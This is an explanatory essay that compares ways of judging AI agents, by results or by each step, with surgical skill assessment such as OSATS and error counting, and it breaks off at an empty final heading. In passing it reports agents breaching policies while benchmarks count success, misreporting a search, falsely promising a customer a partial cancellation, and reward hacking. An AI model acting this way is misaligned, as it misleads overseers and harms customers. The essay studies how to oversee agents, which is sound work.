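# Judging AI agents by how they work or by what they achieve: lessons from the assessment of surgeons

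## Three ways to judge skilled work

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a task through many actions, such as running commands or using websites. People who build or supervise an agent can judge its work by looking only at the result, by scoring each step it took, or by reading the whole run and forming an overall judgement of how well the agent worked. Outcome-based oversight means judging or rewarding an agent by the result alone. Process-based oversight means judging, rewarding or approving it by how it did the work, using either step scores or an overall judgement.

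Teachers of surgery have argued over the same choices since the 1990s. They have also measured how closely two examiners agree about one performance and whether their scores predict what happens to patients. Surgery is very different from running commands on a server, so its lessons may not all carry over. But judging a skilled performer whose results depend partly on luck is much the same problem in both.

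### Agents, trajectories and results

*A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop. The model takes in the state of its surroundings and chooses an action, the action changes the state, and the model chooses again. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In older systems, developers wrote the sequence of steps in advance and knew roughly what the system would do, whereas they learn what an agent did afterwards, from the record of its actions.

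An agent's trajectory is the record of everything it did and observed during a run, including any reasoning it wrote down. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may finish by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

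Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server. The agent copies the data and switches the website over without taking a backup, and customers notice nothing. The run deserves full marks if judged by its result. A checklist, which lists specific steps or errors to mark one by one, would record the missing backup. An experienced engineer reading the trajectory might call the whole run reckless, because a fault halfway through could have permanently destroyed records.

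Researchers often find runs like this when they look for them. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a retailer under written policies. A model judge, a language model that assesses a trajectory or a result, then checked the transcripts for, among other things, whether the agent obeyed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it said it had done and reported data accurately. Between 27% and 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes broke at least one requirement. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models tested, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

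The shares also count breaches without weighing them by seriousness. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines a successor benchmark and finds breaches that outcome scoring misses. In 449 instances the agent wrote to the customer and called a software tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade but which need not affect the result. In 11 others it did sums itself when it should have used the calculator provided, including one where it correctly added $248 and $259. A missing backup is more serious than either kind of breach, but a count of violations would not show that.

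Good work can also end badly. Anthropic describes a benchmark task in which the agent had to write a script but wasn't told where to save it. The automatic test checked one particular location, so an agent could follow the instructions perfectly and still fail. In another case, the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better solution than the test's designers had foreseen. The test marked this as a failure, and the airline might not have considered it good work either.

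The problem is older in medicine. Donabedian (2005), in *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, a reprint of a 1966 paper, points out that many things besides care affect how a patient fares. Similarly, the database agent could take a backup, rehearse the move and still lose the new server to a faulty disk. A patient's results also depend on both what medicine can achieve for the condition and how well the doctor applied it, so an assessor who wants to judge the doctor has to separate the two.

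Some tests of agents now record both the work and the result. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which puts agents through aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, counts a run as successful only if the agent reaches every goal and never breaks a safety constraint. It classifies all other runs as either safe but incomplete, or unsafe. If making a backup were one of the constraints, the database move would count as unsafe no matter how well the website ran afterwards.

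Judging the work separately from its result is harder for a human assessor who knows the result. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 case summaries of complications under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, identical except that a mild injury became severe or the reverse. Experienced anaesthesiologists, who were supposed to be judging the care, were about 30% more likely to call it substandard when the injury was severe. An engineer who knows that the database move worked may well judge it too leniently for the same reason.

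### How surgery came to score technique

For most of the twentieth century, trainee surgeons learned by apprenticeship, and their supervisors judged their skill. *Objective assessment of technical skills in surgery* (Moorthy, Munz and colleagues, 2003) describes these judgements as largely subjective. Supervisors watched without set criteria, and even experienced surgeons disagreed a good deal about the same trainee. Written and oral examinations tested knowledge and clinical ability, but not technical skill. Logbooks counted operations without showing how well the trainee had done them. Death and complication rates depended heavily on which patients the surgeon treated.

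Meanwhile, trainees were getting less practice. According to Moorthy and colleagues, training reforms, limits on working hours and pressure on hospital budgets had nearly halved the number of operations a trainee saw in Britain. A supervisor's general impression of a trainee had been easier to trust when the two had worked together for years.

A group in Toronto responded with an examination called the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skill (OSATS), modelled on an existing test of clinical skills in which candidates move through timed stations. *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents* (Martin and colleagues, 1997) reports a study in which twenty residents (the North American term for doctors in specialist training) took the examination twice, once on live animals and once on bench models, which are tabletop simulations. Examiners scored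 performances with a checklist for the particular operation, a global rating form and a pass/fail judgement. A global rating is an assessor's overall judgement, usually on a few broad scales from 1 to 5. Scores on animals and bench models agreed closely. This mattered because bench models are easier to standardise and Britain banned the use of animals for surgical practice.

In the same year, Reznick, Regehr and colleagues ran a larger version with only bench models (*Testing technical skill via an innovative "bench station" examination*, 1997). Forty-eight residents went through eight stations in two hours, and one surgeon scored each resident at each station using a checklist and a global rating.

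At a station the resident finds a model, a set of instruments and one segment of an operation to carry out in about a quarter of an hour. The task might be to cut out a skin lesion, sew a patch into a vein or join two ends of bowel. A surgeon watches and fills in the forms. On the checklist the examiner marks specific actions as done or not done: whether the resident chose the right suture, say, or placed the stitches at even distances. The global form asks broader questions. It has seven scales:

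- respect for tissue
- time and motion
- instrument handling
- knowledge of instruments
- use of assistants
- flow of the operation and forward planning
- knowledge of the specific procedure

Each scale has short descriptions of what scores of 1, 3 and 5 mean. For respect for tissue, a 1 means the resident often used needless force or damaged tissue with the instruments. A 3 means careful handling with an occasional slip, and a 5 means consistently proper handling with very little damage. These descriptions narrow the examiner's judgement, but the examiner still has to decide what counts as needless force.

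Assessors can decide whether someone passes without relying on the total score. *Self-directed learning by video as a means to improve technical skills* reports a trial in which residents sewed together a pig's bowel that an assistant had cut in half. Two surgeons watched videos showing only the residents' gloved hands and scored them on seven scales, for a maximum of 35 points. The surgeons then passed or failed each resident on general impression, with no cut-off score, so one resident with 24 points could pass and another with the same score could fail.

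### Reliability and predictive validity

A score is worth little if it would have come out differently on another day. Reliability is how far a score would stay the same with another assessor, another case or another occasion. One common way to express it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between performers. Suppose that residents' true skill varies with a standard deviation of 4 points on the 35-point form, and that the choice of examiner and the luck of the day add noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. Variances are the squares of these numbers, so:

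reliability = 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.80

If the noise grows to 4 points, reliability falls to 16 / (16 + 16) = 0.50, and half of the variation between residents' scores is noise. Agreement between examiners in the study by Martin and colleagues averaged between 0.64 and 0.72.

A perfectly repeatable score can still measure something that does not matter. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts later results that do matter. Suppose 100 residents sit an examination and 20 fail. Three years later, 10 of those 20 need extra supervision, as do 8 of the 80 who passed. The risk is 50% among those who failed and 10% among those who passed, so the examination helped predict who would need supervision. If the risk had been 18% in both groups, the examination would not have helped, however closely the examiners agreed.

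Real differences tend to be smaller. *Passing a Technical Skills Examination in the First Year of Surgical Residency* (de Montbrun, Louridas and Grantcharov, 2017) followed Toronto residents who had taken an eight-station OSATS between 2002 and 2012, and compared the ratings that supervisors later gave their technical skill on a scale from 1 to 5. Under one method of setting the pass mark, residents who had passed had a median rating of 4.22 in their second year, against 3.83 for those who had failed. By the fourth year the medians were 4.10 and 3.67. Under two other methods, the groups also differed in the second year, but no longer reliably in the fourth. These ratings were similar to the supervisors' impressions that OSATS was meant to improve on. The study shows that OSATS results predict a later assessment, but it does not show that they predict what happens to patients.

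### What the score is for

How reliable a score has to be depends on its use, and feedback to a learner requires the least reliability. In *Value of an objective assessment tool in the operating room* (Hiemstra, Kolkman and colleagues, 2011), supervising gynaecologists in Leiden filled in a six-scale version of the global form after each operation and went through it with the resident. Across 319 assessments of nine residents, scores rose by an average of 1.10 points, out of 30, each time a resident repeated a procedure. A resident who gets one unfair mark for instrument handling can discuss it with the supervisor and will be assessed again after the next operation. OpenAI similarly lets developers grade an agent's trajectory to find where the agent went wrong, and then change its instructions or tools.

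A score must meet a higher standard when it is used to decide whether to certify a surgeon or deploy an agent. Hiemstra and colleagues advised caution about using their form for certification. Individual assessors' median scores ranged from 18 to the maximum of 30. Some of that spread must reflect differences in the residents and operations they saw, but if a certificate required 24 points, whether a resident passed could also depend on the assessor. OSATS itself had no established pass mark for years, which limited its use in such decisions. Companies make the equivalent decision whenever a new model comes out, and Anthropic says that those with a good set of tests can make it in days, while others need weeks.

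One use of assessment, as the reward in training, has no close counterpart in surgery. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. Yao and colleagues describe the aim as a policy that maximises the expected total reward over a run. One widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, estimates how much better or worse than expected each choice turned out, then raises or lowers the probability of that choice, within a limit that keeps any single update small.

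If the database agent's only reward is one point for a working database, and a run does better than expected, training makes the whole sequence of actions more likely, including going ahead without a backup. A reward for each step could penalize the agent at the step where it skipped the backup. This is a fairly direct inference from how the method works.

Only reward in training directly changes the performer. A surgeon can ignore feedback, and a certificate changes where a surgeon may work but not how skilled the surgeon is. A reward changes the agent's policy without anyone first checking whether the score was fair. The agent can therefore learn from any difference between the score and good work. This is how reward hacking arises, in which an agent scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

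### Surgeon and agent side by side

| In surgery | In the oversight of agents | In the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Agent | The system moving the database |
| Operation | Trajectory | The commands it ran, what it observed and any reasoning it wrote down |
| Patient outcome | Task result | Whether the database works on the new server |
| Examiner | Overseer | The engineer or model judge who assesses the run |

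The pairing is an analogy, so each row needs testing before a finding about surgeons can count as evidence about agents. A surgeon operates on a given patient's gallbladder once, while an agent can attempt the same task many times from the same starting point, which makes luck easier to measure. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. An agent's trajectory also contains every command, whereas an operation leaves a note and perhaps a video. The examiner's row may be the weakest, because OSATS examiners were surgeons scoring trainees on tasks they could do themselves, and an agent's overseer may be someone who could not have moved the database.

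## The case for scoring each step

An overseer who could not have moved the database can still check whether the agent took a backup by looking for the command in the trajectory. People who favour itemised scoring, in surgery and in AI, want as much of an assessment as possible to consist of checks like this. They argue that step scores show where the work went wrong, require less expertise from the assessor, and reveal dangerous steps even when no harm resulted.

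Surgeons have long complained that they can learn little from a patient's result about how to improve. Tang and Cuschieri (2020), in *Objective assessment of surgical operative performance by observational clinical human reliability analysis*, point out that death and complication rates do not show which errors a surgeon made or how they happened. A global rating can be nearly as vague. A trainee who gets 2 out of 5 for instrument handling still doesn't know which part of the operation to practise.

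*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument about language models. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so marking one more attempt as failed adds little information, much less than marking its first four lines as right and the fifth as wrong.

The database agent skipped the backup, which was dangerous even though nothing went wrong. Overseers who look only at results will not discover the habit until a disk fails.

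### Checklists and procedure-specific tools

The simplest instrument is the task checklist. In OSATS it consists of 10 to 30 specific manoeuvres for one task, according to *Evidence in surgical training*. The examiner adds up the marks. Suppose the database agent did everything properly apart from the backup. Its checklist might look like this:

| Step | The agent's run |
|---|---|
| Confirm which database to move | Done |
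| Take a backup | Not done |
| Test that the backup can be restored | Not done |
| Copy the data | Done |
| Compare the copy with the original | Done |
| Switch the website to the new server | Done |
| Check that the website works | Done |
| Write up the changes | Done |

The agent scores 6 out of 8. An agent that took a backup and tested it, but didn't check the website or write up the changes, would get the same score. Most companies would much prefer the second agent. The total doesn't show this difference, so a checklist for serious work needs some items that fail the whole run if the agent misses any one of them.

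Each checklist also fits only one task. *Using the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS) global rating scale* reports that when surgeons at one hospital began scoring trainees during real operations in 2007, they used the global scale, which suits many kinds of surgery.

With a procedure-specific tool, assessors grade each step of an operation instead of ticking it off. *Tools for measuring technical skills during gynaecologic surgery* describes one for keyhole removal of the womb. Its developers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions until they largely agree, and settled on 12 items, each scored from 1 to 5. Two assessors watched videos of 16 surgeons without knowing who was operating. Surgeons who had done more than 200 of these operations scored clearly better than those who had done fewer than 10.

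Haug, Ørntoft and colleagues (2021), in *How can surgical skills in laparoscopic colon surgery be objectively assessed?*, found 14 tools for assessing keyhole colon surgery, of which eight were procedure-specific, five were global and one was based on errors. They graded the published evidence for each tool out of 15. The Competency Assessment Tool, a procedure-specific form with 16 items, scored highest with 13, the error-based tool scored 12, and no global scale scored more than 9. However, one procedure-specific tool scored only 3, and the grades don't show that scoring steps is better in itself, because they partly reflect how much testing each tool's developers had done and reported.

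### Counting errors

An assessor can also record only the surgeon's errors. Observational Clinical Human Reliability Analysis (OCHRA) does this by adapting a technique engineers use in nuclear power and aviation. The assessor watches an unedited video of the operation, divides it into steps, and notes where each error occurred, what kind it was and whether it had consequences.

*Surgical experience and identification of errors in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Humm, Peckham-Cooper and colleagues, 2023) lists ten kinds of error. Six are errors of procedure, in which the surgeon leaves out a step, only partly completes it, repeats it, adds an extra step, substitutes a different one or does a step out of order. The other four are errors of execution, in which the surgeon uses too much force, speed or distance, uses too little of any of these, moves in the wrong direction, or works on the wrong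 object or layer of tissue.

An error is consequential if it does harm or the surgeon has to correct it. An inconsequential error does no harm but could have in slightly different circumstances. Tang and Cuschieri value these as near misses, from which surgeons can learn before a patient suffers. The missing backup would count as an inconsequential error, a step not done.

The method can show which parts of an operation are risky. In a study of 200 gallbladder removals that Tang and Cuschieri review, assessors analysed 38,062 movements and found 2,242 errors, about one in every 17 movements. Such studies also identify "hazard zones" where major errors are most common, such as the small triangle of tissue around the gallbladder's duct and artery. *2D versus 3D laparoscopic total mesorectal excision* reports 1,377 errors in 77 rectal cancer operations, and assessors who watched only the work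 in the pelvis would have missed half of them.

The Generic Error Rating Tool (GERT) works for any keyhole operation. It sorts errors by nine kinds of task, such as grasping or suturing, and by four mechanisms: too much force or distance, too little of either, poor visibility, and an instrument pointing the wrong way. It also distinguishes errors from events, such as bleeding, which may need further action to prevent harm.

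Sanmoto, Kawami and colleagues (2025), in *Error-based assessment of technical performance in pediatric laparoscopic inguinal hernia repair*, applied GERT to 25 operations on children. The two surgeons who scored the operations counted, on average, 273 errors and 32 events across all 25. More than half of the events happened in one of the six steps, sewing around the outer half of the hernia opening, so a trainer would know which step to practise first. Operations with more errors also got lower OSATS ratings, though the same two surgeons gave both scores.

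An error count means little without knowing who did the counting. All three of the following studies applied OCHRA to gallbladder removal:

| Study | Operations | Errors | Errors per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *3D laparoscopy does not reduce operative duration or errors* | 99 | 92 | 0.9 |
| *Assessment of Safety and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* | 106 | 705 | 6.7 |
| The study of 200 operations in Tang and Cuschieri's review | 200 | 2,242 | 11.2 |

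Differences between the patients and surgeons are unlikely to explain all of the twelvefold gap. Faults of execution also made up 75% of errors in the first study but 1–3% in the second. The assessors probably used different thresholds for what counts as an error, so a count from one hospital is a poor benchmark for another.

In a study by Humm and colleagues, surgeons of different seniority marked errors in nine videos of gallbladder surgery. The researchers excluded two volunteers who reported far more errors than the rest, leaving eight. Junior trainees, senior trainees and consultants found similar numbers of errors but classified them differently. Trainees, for example, mostly attributed burns to too much force, speed or time, while consultants attributed them to applying the heat in the wrong direction. Junior trainees also never reported that some operating surgeons had cut in the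 wrong layer of tissue while separating the gallbladder from the liver. Less experienced assessors may therefore be good enough to count errors but less good at explaining them. However, eight people is a small sample, and similar totals don't prove that they all saw the same errors.

Tang and Cuschieri found only 26 eligible studies published over about twenty years, and they blame the amount of work this counting takes.

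### Does step feedback teach better?

*Global versus task-specific postoperative feedback in surgical procedure learning* (Nazari, Bogomolova and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial with 50 medical students in Leiden who had almost no surgical experience. Each student repaired a groin hernia on a simulation model, received about ten minutes of feedback without a score, and then repeated the operation. For half of the students, a researcher went through the OCHRA list and explained how to do each step the student had got wrong. For the others, the researcher went through the seven OSATS scales, using examples from the student's own work.

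| Average improvement | OCHRA feedback | OSATS feedback | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 371 seconds | 275 seconds | 0.027 |
| Distance travelled by the right hand | 53.5 metres | 34.7 metres | 0.046 |
| Performance score, out of 35 | 6.2 points | 4.4 points | 0.100 |

The students who had step feedback became faster and moved more efficiently. They also gained more on the performance score, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The assessors gave this score without knowing which feedback a student had received. They used the OSATS scales, which, if anything, should have helped the students whose feedback had followed those scales.

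The trial has other limits. Most students ran out of time, so the researchers measured time and movement only up to the removal of the hernia sac, a point that 42 of the 50 reached. Everyone had prepared with a step-by-step video, which may have made step-by-step feedback easier to use. The advantage in time appeared only among students who did worse on a test of mentally rotating objects. Nazari and colleagues add that checklists may suit novices while global ratings suit more experienced surgeons. It isn't obvious whether an AI agent is more like a novice or an experienced surgeon.

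### Process reward models

In AI, the closest equivalent of a procedure-specific tool is a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of another model's work. Training one requires many steps labelled good or bad. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes two ways to get them. People can label every step, which produces good labels but is slow and expensive. A program can instead make the model being scored continue many times from the same point and count how often it reaches the right answer. If 14 of 16 continuations succeed after one step and only 3 of 16 after the next, the later step probably contains a mistake.

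The cheaper method judges each step by the results that follow, so it is poorly suited to detecting near misses. If the database agent skips the backup, nearly all continuations will still end with a working database, and the omission will get nearly full marks. These scores would presumably miss any danger that rarely leads to failure.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind published the first thorough comparison of step-based and result-based training, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Using primary-school arithmetic problems, they trained one version of a language model to imitate full worked solutions and another by rewarding only correct final answers. The two versions had similar error rates, 22.3% and 23.5%.

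Annotators then read solutions that had reached the right answer. They found a faulty step in 11.4% of those from the model trained on worked solutions and 19.8% of those from the model trained on answers alone. In one solution, the answer-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and then multiplied the right numbers. The annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would fall to 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake and rise to 31.7% if one was enough.

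Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models to pick the best of 96 attempts, one using people's judgements of each step and another using only whether the final answer was right. When applied to the model that imitated worked solutions, the first cut the share of right answers with faulty steps to 3.5% and the second to 4.4%. The second had also learned to check steps, as its outputs matched people's step labels more often (85%) than the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%).

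Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold elsewhere. A wrong step in arithmetic usually leads to a wrong answer, but in other work bad behaviour can improve the measured result. Skipping the backup is an example, since it saves time and usually does no harm.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI then tried harder mathematics problems with far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. The researchers trained a process reward model on these labels and an outcome reward model on whether final answers were correct. They then used each reward model to pick the best of many solutions written by a single fixed model.

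The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It did better than the outcome reward model, and its lead grew as the number of solutions to choose from increased. On questions from recent science and mathematics examinations, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions, and training on step labels again gave better results.

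Both experiments used models much weaker than today's, and neither involved an agent. Their steps were lines of reasoning, which cannot do direct damage as an agent's actions can, such as deleting a customer's records. Lightman and colleagues also measured success by the final answer, so their experiment is good evidence that step labels help to find right answers but little evidence about whether they make an agent's actions safer.

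### Turning many scores into one

A process reward model gives a number for each step, but choosing between runs takes one number for each run. In Lightman and colleagues' work, a step's score is the estimated probability that the step is correct. They multiplied these to estimate the probability that the whole solution was correct, and also tried taking the lowest score. Another obvious choice is the mean. Suppose three agents each move the database:

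| Run | Step scores | Product | Lowest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 steps at 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.960 |
| B | 4 steps at 0.99, one at 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.912 |
| C | 19 steps at 0.99, one at 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.966 |

Each rule ranks a different run first. Run B has the highest product, mainly because it is short and every extra step adds another chance of error. Run A has the highest minimum score because it has no bad step. Run C has the highest mean because its nineteen good steps make up for one bad one. If that bad step is the missing backup, an overseer who averages the scores will choose the most reckless run.

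Lightman and colleagues got their best results by multiplying the step scores together, which makes sense in mathematics, where one wrong line can ruin a solution. But multiplying would penalise an agent's long run, even though the run may be long because the agent was careful. Taking the lowest step score instead looks better for catching dangerous steps, although one unfairly low score can then give a good run a bad result.

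### Checking an agent's record

Some evaluators check an agent's recorded actions against rules instead of using a trained reward model. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching a company's records. Its conditions specify where the agent has to look, which records it may open and the date after which information is off limits. A program compares these conditions with the log of what the agent searched and opened. No model judges the work, so the same log always gets the same score.

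The program scores both the answer and the trajectory, then applies a penalty for violations:

score = (answer weight × answer score + trajectory weight × trajectory score) × (1 − v)²

Here v is the rate of violations across the agent's tool calls. In one test, the agent reported that a page had not been created, but it had never opened that page. It got 0 for its answer and 0.273 for its trajectory. The weights for this type of question are 0.3 and 0.7, and there were no violations, so its overall score was 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191. Two model judges that were given only the question and the agent's written reply scored it 0.90 and 0.85.

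This comparison is weaker evidence against model judges than it seems. Neither judge saw the log, and the agent's answer was wrong, so anyone with the answer key would also have failed it. The agent answered wrongly in Flynt's other two worked examples as well, so none of the three shows Flynt's main concern, an agent that reaches a right answer from evidence it should not have used. Unlike an answer key, the trajectory score does show why the agent failed.

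Under this penalty, an agent with a violation rate of 50% keeps only a quarter of its score, but one that opened a single forbidden file in 20 calls would keep about 90% (0.95² ≈ 0.90). A violation rate, like a mean, can therefore hide a single serious breach.

Fixed rules also miss faults that depend on context. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, a system built at Huawei that combines rules with a model judge. The rules first flag suspicious outputs, and a program shortens the trajectory while keeping more of the flagged steps. The judge then reads the shortened trajectory once, using a rubric (a set of scoring criteria), and reports which steps went wrong and why.

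Phan and colleagues tested LiteTrajEval on 73 failed runs in which people had already marked the faults. Its rules alone flagged a problem in 57% of the runs by a general-purpose agent system and 31% of those in a simulated shop. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, LiteTrajEval found a problem in 43 of the 44 general-purpose runs and 26 of the 29 shop runs. In those runs it came within three steps of 83% and 82% of the marked faults. With the same model, AgentRx, an older system that makes several model calls for each run, came that close to 45% and 59%, at about six times the cost. Every run in the test had failed, so the figures don't show how often LiteTrajEval would find fault with good work.

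In one run, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of the order. The agent said this was possible and then cancelled the whole order. AgentRx flagged an earlier message in which the agent had broken a rule by writing to the customer and calling a tool at the same time. LiteTrajEval flagged both the false promise and the cancellation.

These results support reporting faults step by step, but not necessarily judging each step separately. LiteTrajEval's judge is given the whole run at once, which may be how it connected the promise with the cancellation.

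### Which steps belong on the list

Critics object that a list of steps assumes there is one correct route. Uesato and colleagues give the example that engineers can measure how much power a computer chip's layout uses, but would need detailed expert knowledge to score each design decision. Surgical lists can be rigid too. In the study of 106 gallbladder operations, most of the errors were repeated or additional steps, and some of those surgeons may simply have been careful. Experts lose marks on checklists for similar reasons.

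Supporters can reply that the list need only contain steps that nobody should skip on any route. There are many good ways to move a database, and all of them include a backup. GroundEval follows this principle by setting conditions on what the agent has to check and what it may not use, while leaving it free to choose its own path. The database checklist could shrink to three lines: take a backup, test it, and keep the old server until the new one has been shown to work. An agent that missed any of them would fail, and the overseer would not count any other steps.

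This answers most of the objection, but step scoring still requires expertise. Much of it is now needed from the author of the list, who has to know which steps are essential, rather than from the assessor. Flynt's software drafts its conditions by observing an agent at work, and a person then corrects the draft. Flynt acknowledges that the draft will omit any check the observed agent had no occasion to make. If the software had observed the database agent, the draft would not have mentioned a backup, and the person correcting it would have had to notice the omission.

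## The case for an overall expert judgement

Supporters of global ratings argue that experienced assessors often see things that nobody thought to put on a checklist. An engineer who has moved many databases, for example, would notice a missing backup without a list. Supporters also argue that much of what makes a performer good, such as waiting for the right moment or changing the plan when something unexpected happens, does not divide into steps.

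### What a list of steps misses

Qureshi and Ali (2013), in *Assessment of competence for caesarean section with global rating scale*, argue that how well a surgeon does the steps matters more than how many they do. Trainees take more shortcuts as they gain experience, and their teachers accept this as a sign of growing expertise, but a checklist records each shortcut as an omission.

An agent can also lose marks on a checklist for using a good but unusual method. Suppose a second agent locks the old database so that nothing can change it, copies the data across, and keeps the old server for a month, but never runs a backup command. An assessor following the checklist would mark the backup step as not done, while an engineer would see that the locked server can serve as the backup.

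Automatic tests of code have the same weakness. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions.

The best-known evidence that checklists undervalue experts comes from psychiatric interviews, not surgery. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students, 14 family medicine residents and 14 practising family doctors. (OSATS was modelled on the OSCE, or objective structured clinical examination.) Each participant interviewed two actors playing patients, for 15 minutes each, and an examiner scored them with a yes/no checklist and a global rating. The practising doctors got the highest global ratings and the lowest checklist scores.

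*A Closer Look at Checklist Scoring and Global Rating for Four OSCE Stations* (Sim et al., 2015) gives the usual explanation for why experts can score low on checklists, which is that they recognise a familiar pattern quickly and need fewer steps to reach a decision. On a checklist of 20 questions, for example, a student might ask 16 and score 16. A doctor who suspects the right diagnosis after five questions, asks four more to test it, and then stops would score 9.

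The experiment is less conclusive than its title suggests. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they got the diagnosis right, so the examiners may have been rewarding a confident manner as well as better judgement. In later examinations of hospital residents, checklist scores rose with training about as much as global ratings did at most stations. Checklists have also changed. Homer, Fuller and colleagues write in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* that many now focus on key features of the task or give some items more weight, so an expert need not lose marks for skipping minor questions.

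The kind of task also matters. Sim and colleagues compared checklist scores with global ratings for 185 final-year medical students. The correlation was 0.88 at a station testing communication but only 0.62 at one testing a practical procedure, and the researchers recommend checklists for procedures. Part of the gap may come from their global scale, which had only three levels, so students with anything from 6 to 10 marks out of 10 on the checklist could all get a "pass".

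Still, the recommendation makes sense for agents that change things. A doctor who skips a question can ask it later if the diagnosis doesn't fit, but an agent can't back up a disk after it has failed.

### The OSATS global form

The OSATS global form exists in slightly different versions. Hiemstra and colleagues merged the two scales about instruments, while *Simulation as tool for evaluating and improving technical skills* keeps them separate. Put together, the descriptions for the seven scales are roughly as follows:

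| Scale | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for tissue | Often uses needless force or damages tissue | Careful, with occasional accidental damage | Consistently appropriate, with minimal damage |
| Time and motion | Makes many unnecessary moves | Efficient, with some unnecessary moves | As economical and efficient as possible |
| Instrument handling | Repeatedly tentative or awkward | Competent, but sometimes stiff | Fluid, with no awkwardness |
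| Knowledge of instruments | Often asks for the wrong instrument or uses an unsuitable one | Knows most of the names and chooses suitable instruments | Clearly familiar with all the instruments needed |
| Use of assistants | Places assistants badly or doesn't use them | Uses them well most of the time | Always uses them to the best advantage |
| Flow and forward planning | Often stops, seeming unsure what to do next | Plans ahead somewhat and makes reasonable progress | Has clearly planned the operation and moves through it effortlessly |
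| Knowledge of the procedure | Needs instructions at most steps | Knows all the important steps | Familiar with every aspect |

In Leiden, supervisors had to apply the descriptions regardless of the resident's stage of training, so a beginner could expect low marks.

Assessors can adapt the form easily because it isn't tied to one operation. *Assessment of Implicit Gender Bias During Evaluation of Procedural Competency* describes a version for chest drains and lumbar punctures that leaves out the scale for use of assistants. In the study of children's hernia repairs, the assistant mainly held the camera, so Sanmoto and colleagues took that scale to mean how well the surgeon directed the camera.

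Keyhole surgery also has its own form, the Global Operative Assessment of Laparoscopic Skills (GOALS). It has five scales (depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, tissue handling and autonomy) and a maximum score of 25. In the version printed in *Description of the Dunning-Kruger effect in general surgery residents during laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a surgeon with the lowest score for depth perception often overshoots the target, makes wide swings and is slow to correct them. The robotic equivalent, the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills (GEARS), has six scales because it replaces tissue handling with sensitivity to force and adds control of the robot.

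These specialised forms may not add much. In *General Versus Technique-Specific Surgical Skills Assessments* (Steigerwald, Park and colleagues, 2015), three surgeons used both OSATS and GOALS to score 33 residents removing patients' gallbladders. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.975, and Steigerwald and colleagues question whether keyhole surgery needs a separate form.

Global scales are popular with researchers. The systematic review *Objective technical skills assessment in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* found 23 studies of them in gallbladder surgery, 14 of procedure-specific tools and eight of error-based tools.

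However, the OSATS form leaves out much of what its supporters value. *Using the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS) global rating scale* notes that it doesn't assess decision-making, communication or leadership, because its designers made it for bench models and animals. A surgeon could get full marks for skilfully performing an operation the patient did not need. A form for agents would have to assess such decisions, since an agent often chooses what to do as well as how to do it.

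### Rating the database agent

Here is one way to adapt the seven scales and apply them to the agent that moved the database without a backup. The scores are only illustrative:

| Scale for agents | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Care with data and systems | 1 | A fault during the move could have destroyed customer records |
| Economy of action | 5 | It ran hardly any unnecessary commands |
| Handling of tools | 4 | Its commands were correct, with one small slip |
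| Choice of tools | 4 | It used suitable software for copying and comparing data |
| Use of people and other agents | 2 | It didn't ask whether anyone had a recent backup |
| Planning | 2 | It had no way to recover if the copy failed |
| Knowledge of the task | 2 | It knew most of the important steps but missed an essential one |

The agent scores 20 out of 35, an average of about 2.9 per scale, which looks mediocre rather than dangerous. It gets full marks for economy partly because it skipped the backup. Adding up the scales therefore hides the problem, much as adding up a checklist does.

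An assessor can avoid this by also giving a separate verdict, as the surgeons did when they passed or failed residents on general impression. An engineer would probably fail this run whatever the total. Developers can also use the reasons in the right-hand column to see what to fix, which they couldn't do with a bare "fail".

The second agent, which locked the old server and kept it, could get 4 or 5 for care. The engineer giving that score would need to understand databases well enough to know the method was safe. A less experienced assessor might give it a 1.

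### Expert review of agents' code

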